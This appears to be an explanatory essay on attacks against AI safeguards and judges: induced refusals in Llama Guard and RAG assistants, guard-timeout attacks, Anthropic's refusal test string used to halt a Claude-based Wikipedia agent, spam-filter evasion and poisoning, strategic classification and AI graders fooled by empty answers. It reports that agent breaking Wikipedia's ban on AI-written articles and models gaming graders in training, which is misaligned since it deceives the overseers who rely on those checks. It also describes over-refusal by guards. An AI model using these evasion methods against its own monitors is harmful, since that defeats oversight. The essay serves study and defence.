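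Many services also use a guard model, a separate AI model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use Claude, distinguishes the model's own refusals from those of separate classifiers, which can cut an answer off partway through.

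Adding a guard makes evasion harder but induced false positives easier, because a harmful request has to get past both layers, while an attacker who wants a harmless request refused only has to trigger one. Suppose evasion works 10 percent of the time against each layer, and an induced refusal works 50 percent of the time. If the layers err independently, evasion gets past both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, and at least one layer refuses the harmless request 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of the time.

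Outsiders can reach both layers because the software combines the operator's instructions, a template, the earlier conversation, any web pages or files the assistant has opened, and the user's question into one long text, called the prompt. The model processes all of it, and the guard may too, but neither can reliably identify who wrote which part. Checking web pages is useful because attackers hide commands for the model in them, a technique called prompt injection. But if a guard flags something in a web page, the user's request fails.

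### Short text that triggers a guard

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (October 2024, revised April 2025), Zhang, Xiong and Mao looked for short texts that would make a safeguard reject any harmless request they were added to. They assumed that the attacker could insert text into the template that a user's software wraps around every request, for example by exploiting a software flaw or persuading the user to download a doctored template.

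The attack worked best when the attacker also knew the guard's parameters, the numbers that determine how it classifies text. That is realistic for Llama Guard, because anyone can download it. The researchers' program attached an openly harmful request to various harmless ones, which made the guard reject most of them. It then repeatedly replaced or deleted parts of the harmful text and kept versions that still triggered the guard, giving priority to short ones that no longer resembled the original in meaning. This produced nearly meaningless fragments. Fragments of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 reject over 97 percent of harmless requests, including maths problems, programming tasks and general questions.

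The table shows the share of harmless requests each system refused when the researchers put the text at the end of the request and allowed the text to contain any characters. Vicuna and the two GPT models answer requests, while the Llama Guard models only classify them.

| System | Attacker knows the parameters | Attacker sees only the answers | Attacker reuses text made for Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
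| Llama Guard | 96.3% | not tested | 27.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | not tested | 65.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | – |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | not tested | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 52.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 15.5% | 0.7% |

Llama Guard 3 rejected 85 percent of the requests even when the attacker could only submit text and read the answers. Keeping a guard's parameters secret therefore offers little protection if attackers can query it freely. GPT-4o resisted the attack much better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning made it less sensitive to meaningless text, but they didn't test this, and GPT-4o isn't usually classed as a reasoning model.

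The newer Llama Guard models were more vulnerable than the first one. Averaged over seven settings where each model's parameters were known, the attack succeeded about 76 percent of the time on the first version, 90 percent on the second and 93 percent on the third. Zhang and colleagues think developers have paid too little attention to false positives that attackers induce. That is plausible, since a developer who measures false positives only on ordinary requests wouldn't notice the problem.

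The researchers also poisoned GPT models through fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. After training on ten examples of harmless requests being refused, GPT-3.5 refused 57 percent of the harmless test requests. In a second test, they used twenty examples to teach it to refuse mainly when a request contained an innocuous trigger sentence, and it refused 78 percent of those requests. GPT-4o refused only 2 percent in the first test and 13 percent in the second. This attack requires control over the training examples, which an outsider normally doesn't have.

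Two existing defences did more harm than good. One randomly altered parts of the request, and the other added text designed to counteract the attack. They lowered the attack's success rate, at best to around 40 percent. But with these defences, the guard caught less than 30 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of harmless ones when handling normal requests. If those rates were exactly 30 and 10 percent, and 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, the guard would flag 30 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones, so only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

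The attack assumes that the attacker can change files on a user's computer, which limits the danger. Someone with that access can usually do worse than cause refusals, although Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals are harder to notice than a crash. A user who inspects the template can also find and delete the inserted text.

### Planted documents

An attacker doesn't need access to the user's software if the assistant looks up documents that strangers can edit. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents such as Wikipedia or a discussion forum and add the most relevant ones to the prompt.

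In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each question they wanted an assistant to refuse. Each document described a made-up risk related to the question. For a question that asks for a person's name, the document might describe a court order that forbids anyone to reveal it. The documents contain no commands to the model, so filters that look for prompt injection usually miss them.

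The researchers used one model to write and revise each document until it ranked high enough in a simulated search and made another model refuse to answer. They then added the document to a test system they hadn't queried while preparing it, which avoids the repeated probing that might alert an operator. An earlier method needed an average of 3,913 model calls per question, many of them to the target system. Theirs needed nine, all on the attacker's side.

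The researchers tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three public datasets, excluding questions that a model couldn't answer even without the attack. With a filter screening new documents for prompt injection, the models failed to answer an average of 62.1 percent of the questions. The best of five rival attacks in each test produced an average failure rate of 37.1 percent. Without the filter, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed to answer 68.5 to 94.5 percent of the questions, depending on the dataset.

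Documents also worked on models they weren't written for. Those developed on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, made GPT-5.2 fail on 83.3 percent of questions in one dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models to refuse similar things. The results are consistent with that explanation, but also with a shared tendency to believe detailed documents. Either way, a service can't rely on a second company's model to correct the first, just as it can't treat antivirus products that copy each other as independent checks.

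None of the six defences tested with GPT-5.2 worked consistently. Rewording questions before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 68.5 to 43.8 percent on one dataset but hardly changed it on the others. A fake-news classifier reduced it from 76.3 to 53.7 percent on one dataset but by about one percentage point on another. Some filters slightly increased the success rate, probably because they discarded useful documents and kept the planted one.

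Li and colleagues ran all their tests on public benchmarks, so moderators had no chance to remove the documents. The attacker has to know roughly what people will ask, because each document targets one question. That makes the attack better suited to blocking questions about a particular person or product than to disabling a whole assistant. The success rate counts every response in which the model declined or said it couldn't answer, some of which may have had nothing to do with safety.

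### Guards that don't finish

Guarding an agent is harder, because deleting a file may be right in one task and disastrous in another. Some developers therefore use a language model as the guard. It reads the user's task, what the agent has seen so far and the agent's proposed action. The agent waits while the guard writes an analysis and then allows or blocks the action.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that text in a web page or file can make a guard's analysis extremely long. Earlier attacks gave a model difficult puzzles, but guards mostly ignored them because they were unrelated to the guards' task. The new text imitates the guard's own safety checklist and extends it, so the guard works through the additions too. The researchers developed the text on one open model and tested it on eight, including that one. The analysis became 13 to 63 times longer,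 depending on the model and the test. Six earlier attacks lengthened it by at most 20 percent on the one model used for the comparison.

In a more realistic test, an agent carried out ten tasks in an online shop built for the experiment. The guard normally took 1.3 seconds per step, but hidden text on the pages increased this to 35 seconds. An operator who sets a time limit for the guard has to decide whether to allow or block actions it hasn't finished reviewing. When Zhou and colleagues set a limit of 30 seconds and allowed unreviewed actions, the agent completed a purchase after ten of its eleven checks had timed out. When they blocked unreviewed actions instead, the system stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of the ten tasks, compared with five without the attack.

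Blocking an action when the guard times out produces an induced false positive, even though the guard never judged the action harmful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether the system blocks or allows actions after a timeout. But an operator could set a different policy for each type of action, so that the agent goes ahead with harmless, reversible actions, such as opening a product page, and asks the user before making a payment. An attacker could still cause delays and annoyance but couldn't use a timeout to push a payment through.

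Delays can also spread to other agents. In a test with several agents, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times the normal duration, though the average was no more than about ten times normal. Agents that shared a guard with an affected agent waited about two minutes for their turn. Limiting each agent's share of the guard's time should reduce this problem.

The evidence is weaker for some of the study's other claims. Zhou and colleagues write that stronger reasoning models get stuck for longer, but in their web test the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed by a factor of 7 and the older, simpler GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28. One guard for desktop agents gave brief answers and resisted the planted text until the researchers forced it to keep writing past its normal stopping point. An attacker who can only plant text couldn't do that, so the 18-fold increase they report for this guard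 doesn't show what such an attacker could achieve.

### Anthropic's test string

Anthropic's guide for developers used to include a test string, a long sequence of characters that made Claude refuse every time. Developers could use it to test how their software handled an answer that broke off halfway, without writing a request that violated Anthropic's rules. The guide's instructions were to send the string as the prompt, but it also worked when Claude read it in a web page or file.

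Some people used this to keep Claude out. Aphyr, a blogger who was getting a lot of AI-generated spam, added the string to every page of his site. When he asked Claude about one of them, he got a notice that the safety filters had flagged the chat and paused it. Website owners can reasonably object to AI systems reading their work, but the string stopped the reader's whole conversation, not just Claude's access to the page.

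In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor used the string against an agent called TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent, which ran on Claude, had created articles despite Wikipedia's ban on AI-written ones. *The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, states that its operator had set a general direction and didn't review the edits before they appeared. After editors noticed, one of them put the string on the agent's talk page, where users leave messages, and the agent fell silent. An editor tried again about a week later, but the operator had apparently changed the code, and the string had no effect.

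clawtom, in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes what happened on the operator's side. Each time the agent fetched the talk page, its session ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of the usage policy, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, apparently because the string was still in the agent's stored history, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The blog isn't a neutral source, and The Wikipedian points out that it left out a complaint the agent had made against the editors. But the delay is believable, because Anthropic now warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response and won't show up if they monitor only errors.

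TomWikiAssist was breaking Wikipedia's rules, so it was not an innocent target. But the same message could have stopped any Claude agent that read the page, including one only looking something up for a user.

The string could also block later messages in a conversation, because chat software usually stores the conversation and sends all of it to the model with every new message. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warns that a single stored copy of the string can therefore block all further requests until someone removes it. He adds that if a service uses Claude to check users for violations, a user could plant the string in their own session to stop the check.

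The agent's blog compares the string with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus products flag so that people can check whether their scanner works. Both exist for testing, and anyone can place either one where it will cause trouble. A scanner that quarantines the test file normally leaves other files alone, but a refusal triggered by the string stopped the conversation and could block later ones. Anthropic could have prevented most of this by making the string work only when it was the entire prompt, which is how the guide told developers to use it.

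Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had stopped the string from triggering refusals. The company's current guide doesn't contain it. An attacker would now have to find other text that reliably sets off the classifiers. Anthropic also recommends automatically retrying refused requests on another Claude model. That should help when only one model refuses, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that a planted document could often make the other model refuse too.

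### Broad refusals or misplaced trust

Malware found in June 2026 carried text meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis explaining that conventional detection methods, including pattern matching and monitoring the program's behaviour, still worked. An AI scanner could also treat a refusal as suspicious and send the file to another tool or a person.

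These attacks may all work because AI systems refuse too readily. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which models rejected harmless requests because of sensitive words or topics. According to spokes-wiki's *Claude API* (2026), a second-hand summary of Anthropic's documentation, harmless work in cybersecurity and biology can also trigger Claude's classifiers. Attackers then only need to supply material that already causes false alarms.

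Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this. When they banned a list of toxic words from the inserted text, the attack's success rate on the first Llama Guard fell from 93 to 81 percent. The ban made no difference on Llama Guard 3, so reacting less strongly to those words wouldn't have protected that model. Narrower refusals would also let more harmful requests through.

Frichette instead blames developers who put untrusted text into a prompt without safeguards, and calls the test string an integration risk rather than a flaw in Claude. The analysis Schneier quotes blames scanners that don't clearly mark the file as untrusted data. A dangerous sentence in a file doesn't show that the person having it checked has asked for anything dangerous.

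This is the better explanation for the test string and the malware. But developers can't exempt documents from checks, because users would then put forbidden requests in a file and ask the model to answer them. Separating data from requests also wouldn't stop Li and colleagues' attack. Their documents contain no request, only a false claim that answering would be illegal or dangerous, and a model can accept that claim while treating the document purely as information. This mistake is closer to Google accepting a false copyright notice.

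Developers can make agents less dependent on such judgments by enforcing limits outside the model. An agent without permission to make payments can't make one, whatever instructions a web page contains, so there is less need for its guard to react to every suspicious sentence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, 2026) reports results consistent with fixed external rules being harder to attack than detection inside the model, but does not treat this as established. Such rules can limit what an agent does, but a person or system still has to read a chatbot's answer about chemistry to judge whether it is dangerous.

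## Spam filters and the theory of studying a judge

Researchers got Llama Guard 3 to reject harmless requests just by submitting text and reading its verdicts. Spammers can study a filter the same way, by opening a test account, sending it messages and seeing which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek worked out how many messages that takes in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). They considered it unrealistic to assume, as earlier research had, that the attacker already knew the filter perfectly.

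### Learning a filter from its answers

In Lowd and Meek's framework, a spammer has written the ideal sales pitch, but the filter blocks it. Any change makes the pitch less effective, so the spammer looks for the cheapest change that gets it through. The framework represents a message as a list of features, such as the words it contains. If *b* is the ideal message and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit, sending a different message *x* costs

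*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

The spammer knows these costs and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. They can submit any other message, but learn only whether it passes. To succeed, they must find the lowest-cost message that passes, or one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimum. The number of queries must grow no faster than polynomially, for example as the square or the cube, with the number of features and the complexity of the filter. With 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10³⁰ possible messages, far too many to try, whereas 100 cubed is a million.

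In the simplest case, a filter scores each message from 0 to 100 on a single feature and blocks everything above a hidden threshold. A spammer who can control the score sends a message that scores 50. If it arrives, the threshold is in the upper half and the next message should score 75; if it doesn't, the next should score 25. Each result halves the remaining range, so seven messages narrow it to 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 points. Ten more would make the estimate roughly a thousand times more precise.

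Lowd and Meek mainly studied linear filters, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When features can take any value, the spammer starts with a blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match a message that passes, until the filter's result changes. The last feature changed must have some weight, so the spammer adjusts it, repeatedly halving the range of possible values, until the message is close to the threshold. The spammer then finds the relative weights by measuring how far each other feature has to move to change the result. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight for its cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets a spammer as close to the minimum cost as they like, with polynomially many queries.

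Many spam filters only record whether a word appears, so the spammer can't search by repeatedly halving a range of values. Even finding out whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the spammer can exploit the filter while knowing only part of its rule. They start from a message that passes and list how it differs from the ideal pitch. They then try undoing one of these changes, or replacing two of them with a single new one, and keep each version that still passes. Once no such step works, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best message that passes, provided that the spammer considers every change equally bad.

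Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. When the simulated spammer could choose from the 1,000 most common English words, the median attack took about 10,000 queries and changed 12 words on one filter, and took about 25,000 queries and changed 34 words on the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians rose to 119,000 and 261,000 queries. The median attack changed between 10 and 17 percent more words than the minimum needed, and the worst changed 50 percent more.

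These figures leave out the runs in which the simulated spammer never found a word to start from, which were 16 percent for one filter and 28 percent for the other. A provider would probably notice ten thousand test messages. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and thought that a spammer with some knowledge of filters would need far fewer queries. They left open whether it would work against a filter that gives inconsistent answers or one that its operator retrains often.

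### Poisoning the training mail

A spammer can also change what the filter learns. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested two such attacks on SpamBayes. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives, and that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers. The attacker's messages always enter the training set as spam. This restriction makes the attack more realistic, since an honest employee would correctly label them as spam.

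If *s* is the share of spam containing a word and *h* is the share of legitimate mail containing it, SpamBayes gives the word a basic score of

*s* / (*s* + *h*)

SpamBayes then adjusts the score towards a neutral value if the word is rare. In a training set with 5,000 messages of each kind, a client's surname that appears in 50 legitimate messages and one spam message has a basic score of 0.02, so it counts strongly in a message's favour. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages that all contain the surname, the score rises to 0.67. A common word is harder to discredit. The same attack on a word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages would only raise its score from 0.02 to 0.18.

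The attacker can discredit as many words as possible by putting a whole dictionary into every message. Nelson and colleagues tried this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old system of discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it contained slang and common misspellings. When attack messages made up 1 percent of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. Most users would switch off such a filter, which would also let the spam in.

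The 1 percent is a share of messages, and the attack messages were extremely long. At 2 percent, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail. Limiting the length of training messages would make the attack much harder. All of these tests used stored mail, mostly from the collapsed energy company Enron, so no administrator had a chance to notice anything odd.

The other attack blocks one chosen message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably include, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. In the tests, 300 attack messages were added to a training set of 5,000. The paper gives this as 16 percent of the original mail, but it is 6 percent. The attack changed SpamBayes's classification of 60 percent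 of the targets even when the attacker guessed only 30 percent of the words in the target message. A well-informed attacker could keep the message out of the inbox about 90 percent of the time. There were only 20 target messages, so these percentages are rough.

Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it causes too many mistakes. It caught every dictionary message and didn't discard any of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it failed against the attack on a single bid, because a message that will only block next month's bid does little damage to mail the customer already has. Chung and Mok's attack on tomorrow's web addresses got past the target system's safeguard for the same reason.

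A second defence let the filter choose new thresholds based on the training mail. Since the dictionary attack raised the scores of both spam and legitimate messages, Nelson and colleagues hoped that higher thresholds would still separate them. The filter stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it marked nearly all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1 percent of the training set. This would have left users to sort most of the spam by hand.

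### People who adapt to a rule

Honest people also study the systems that judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with unread books without breaking any rule, and the number would no longer predict how well a child does at school.

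Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. A person with features *x* then chooses new features *x*′ to maximise

*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

where *c* is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so nobody will spend more than that. The institution knows this when it chooses *f*. It wants its decisions, after everyone has adapted, to match what people deserved on their original features as often as possible.

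Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a score of at least 70, and a loan is worth 2 to each applicant. Raising a score by 10 points costs an applicant 1 and doesn't make them any more likely to repay. If the lender sets the pass mark at 70, everyone who starts at 50 or above can reach it for 2 or less. (An applicant at exactly 50 only breaks even. This example assumes they go ahead, although in Hardt and colleagues' version they wouldn't.) The lender can accept only those who start at 70 or above by moving the mark to 90, because nobody below 70 can reach that for 2 or less. But an honest applicant at 70, who would have passed for free before, must now spend the full value of the loan to pass.

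The table shows what happens with 100 applicants whose original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so that 30 of them qualify.

| Pass mark | Who gets through | Unqualified people accepted | Average cost to a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 and above | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 60 and above | 10 | 0.17 |
| 90 | 70 and above | 0 | 0.67 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column the social burden, the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They proved that if an institution becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming, the social burden must rise. The proof assumes that looking more qualified always costs more. It implies that the most accurate rule may not be the best one, not that institutions should ignore gaming. In the table, moving the mark from 70 to 80 removes half the mistakes for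 a quarter of the burden, so a lender that cared about both might stop at 80.

The example also assumes that points cost everyone the same. Suppose a rich applicant pays 0.5 for each 10 points and a poor one pays 2. With the mark at 90, the rich applicant can reach it from a starting score of 50, while the poor one needs to start at 80. The lender would then accept some unqualified rich people and reject some qualified poor ones. Milli and colleagues showed that when every change costs one group more, raising the mark never narrows the gap in burden between the groups and usually widens it.

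A similar problem appeared in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the minimum score for a loan therefore increased the burden on creditworthy black borrowers more than on creditworthy white ones, however hard the researchers assumed it was to gain a point. Nobody had measured how hard it actually was, so the study shows which group would lose more but not how much.

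Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way for an institution to calculate a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost. The book example is one of these, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. The method ranks people by how expensive their features would be to acquire, then sets the cutoff high enough to allow for the 2 that everyone is willing to spend.

They tested the method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people review places. Half of the posts were spam. Their rule gave little weight to features that spammers can change freely, such as the number of words, and more to those that matter to the spammer's business, such as contact details. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only slightly and the assumptions about how much each change would hurt a spammer were partly wrong. But the researchers only simulated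 the spammers' adaptation, and they admit that the figures behind these assumptions were rather arbitrary.

For other kinds of cost, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result. It proves that, unless P = PLS, no method can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve, in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that P = PLS, which would mean that a large class of problems usually tackled by step-by-step improvement all have fast solutions.

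Both results concern the hardest cases an institution could face and how difficult it is to find the best rule. The lender with a single score can find its best rule with simple arithmetic. Neither result shows that attackers can beat every rule.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control something, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this breakdown can happen.

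| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure tracks the goal only imperfectly | A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Height helps in basketball, but someone 2.7 metres tall probably has an illness that makes it hard to run |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal | Buying unread books doesn't improve a child's schoolwork |
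| Adversarial | People with other goals manipulate the measure | Rat catchers in Hanoi cut off rats' tails and let the rats go |

In French colonial Vietnam, the authorities paid rat catchers a bounty for each tail. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), the catchers released the rats to breed and produce more tails.

Only the adversarial variant needs an opponent. A lender that accepts the applicants with the highest scores will get some who were just lucky, even if nobody has tried to raise their score. *Embedded Agency* describes this regressional kind as the easiest to correct, because a lender can estimate from past loans how much of a high score is usually luck. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because the lender may have no past cases that resemble the extreme one. The extremal kind can also affect AI systems that developers train to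 get high scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that the form depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If a few loan applicants have hugely inaccurate scores, most of the very highest scores will belong to them, and a lender that accepts only the top scorers will do worse than a less selective one.

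### Can attackers exploit any judge?

Some judges can't be exploited. A filter that blocks every message lets no spam through, though it is useless. Lowd and Meek give a less extreme example, a filter that accepts exactly two messages. A spammer who has one of them can find the other, which would sell more, only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages. Real filters have to accept a huge variety of mail from strangers, which gives an attacker many more ways to get spam through.

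In practice, attacks are limited by their cost. Suppose an attacker needs *N* queries at a price of *k* each and can use what they learn *m* times before the operator changes the rule. If each success is worth *v*, the attack pays when

*Nk*/*m* + *c*(*x*, *x*′) < *v*

For a spammer, 10,000 queries at one cent each cost $100, or a hundredth of a cent per message when spread over a million messages. A person who wants one mortgage can't apply 10,000 times and has only one loan to spread the cost over. But people can share what they learn. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who discussed in private chat groups how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

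Even three answers would narrow the lender's pass mark to a 12.5-point range. An applicant who aimed for the top of that range to be safe would waste at most 1.25, which is a lot when acceptance is worth 2 but trivial when it is worth 50. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information about a rule may leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions.

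*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies people who have only a rough idea of the rule used to judge them. An institution could tell them truthfully that its rule is one of several possibilities, but choosing the best set of possibilities to announce is NP-hard if people's prior beliefs can take any form.

Random answers also slow an attacker down. Suppose the spam filter with the hidden threshold gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The spammer could send each of the seven test messages five times and go with the majority result. That takes 35 messages instead of seven, and the chance of getting at least one of the seven answers wrong is about 6 percent. This method fails if the filter always makes the same mistake on the same message, but the spammer might get around that by varying a detail that doesn't affect the score. The filter would also misjudge a tenth of everyone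 else's mail, so this much randomness would hurt ordinary users more than the spammer.

Having to make expensive changes is a stronger obstacle. A spammer can easily add harmless words, but removing the link to the shop defeats the purpose of the message. Knowing the rule perfectly doesn't help if every change that gets past the filter costs more than the message would earn.

The best measures are ones people can raise only by getting better at what the institution cares about. A borrower who pays off a debt, for example, may raise their credit score and also become less likely to default. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, worked out exactly when a rule can encourage such effort instead of gaming. In their model, an institution announces a rule and a person then decides how to divide a fixed amount of effort. *Stateful Strategic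 Regression* later extended the model to several rounds.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's exam mark and 1 point to their homework mark, while an hour of copying adds 3 points to homework and nothing to the exam. If the exam has weight *a* and homework has weight *b*, an hour of studying earns 2*a* + *b* and an hour of copying earns 3*b*. The student will study if *a* is greater than *b*, so a teacher can encourage studying by giving the exam more weight than homework.

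Now suppose somebody sells leaked exam papers, and an hour with them adds 4 points to the exam mark. An hour split evenly between the papers and copying homework adds 2 points to the exam mark and 1.5 to the homework mark. Studying adds no more than that to either mark, so no weighting of the two can make it the better choice. A more complicated formula wouldn't help either, unless it sometimes lowered the grade when marks rose. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever any "reasonable" rule can encourage the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. The teacher therefore needs a different test, such as an exam with new questions.

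To choose such measures, an institution must know which changes cause real improvement. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt argue that much of the earlier work on gaming was really about this causal problem. A correlation between books at home and school results doesn't show whether buying books would help. To find out, a school would have to give books to some families and compare the results, or find another way to separate the effect of the books from that of the parents who own them.

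*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) examines what happens when the people being judged don't fully know the rule, the causes behind it, or both. A borrower who doesn't realise that paying off debt raises their score has less reason to do it. Even when people have full information, finding a rule that encourages the right effort is in general a non-convex problem, so an institution that improves its rule step by step can get stuck on a mediocre one.

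The theory therefore supports the narrower claim that attackers can exploit a judge if changing the evidence it relies on takes less money or effort than a favourable decision is worth, and if they can learn which changes work without too much effort. Lowd and Meek proved that this learning takes little effort for linear filters whose features the attacker knows. For other judges, such as Llama Guard 3, the evidence that attackers can learn this is mostly experimental.

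This claim also covers attackers who want a decision against someone else, although strategic classification assumes that people change only their own features. Suppose a saboteur can lower a rival's score with the lender by 10 points for every 1 spent. The rival starts at 95 and will spend up to 2 to recover, which is enough to regain 20 points. If the pass mark is 70, the saboteur has to push the rival below 50, which costs more than 4.5. If the mark is 90, the saboteur only has to push the rival below 70, which costs just over 2.5. The higher mark stops unqualified people from gaming their way in, but it also makes it cheaper to get a qualified person rejected.

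## Automated graders and those they grade

AI models now grade student essays, review research papers and score other AI models' answers, mostly because human judgment is slow and expensive. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) notes that a new chatbot may need weeks or months to collect enough votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes a similar shortage of reviewers in science, where submissions are surging and reviewers are tired. AAAI, a large AI conference, has begun giving every paper an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human reviews.

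An AI grader usually receives a single text containing its instructions, the question, the work to be graded and sometimes a reference answer. It gives a score, picks the better of two answers, or decides whether an answer is correct. Developers use these verdicts to rank and train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. With a yes-or-no grader, the reward is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

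The training therefore favours whatever the grader accepts, which isn't always good work. Suppose a model solves a share *p* of the problems, and the grader accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Honest attempts then earn an average reward of

0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

Now suppose the grader also accepts an empty answer 12 percent of the time. If the model solves 30 percent of the problems, honest attempts earn 0.32 on average, compared with 0.12 for empty answers. If it solves only 5 percent, honest attempts earn 0.095, which is less than empty answers earn. On an impossible problem, an honest attempt earns a reward only when the grader makes a mistake. Strategic classification describes people who adapt to a rule on purpose, but a model in training can end up gaming its grader by trial and error.

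### One answer to every question

Zheng and colleagues used a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every question, to show how badly a grader could fail. They tested it on three chatbot benchmarks, with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the grader.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Constant answer | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Comparisons won against a GPT-4 model, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
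| Arena-Hard-Auto | Comparisons won against an older GPT-4 model | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Quality from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error, but a human reader would have given the answer no credit. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful answer confused the grader about which part of the text it was judging. Zheng and colleagues developed that answer without using the benchmarks' own questions, so keeping those questions secret wouldn't have prevented the attack.

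AI graders tend to prefer long answers, so AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for length. This adjustment helped another kind of gaming, submitting the same answer to every question. That answer was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9 to 86.5 percent.

These scores don't describe today's graders. Newer tests of AI agents often use a program to check a result, such as whether software works, instead of having a model pick the better answer. Many AI graders now also receive a reference answer, which should make grading easier because they only have to check whether two answers agree.

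### Empty answers and a repair

Many graders accept responses that contain no solution, even when they have a reference answer to compare against. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run went wrong (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model had started to reply with only a short opening phrase, and its grader, a large open model called Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding it.

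They then tried ten empty answers, such as bare punctuation, on ten existing graders and two they had repaired. The table shows how often some of these graders accepted the answers across five sets of questions. The worst case is the highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
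| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude-4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
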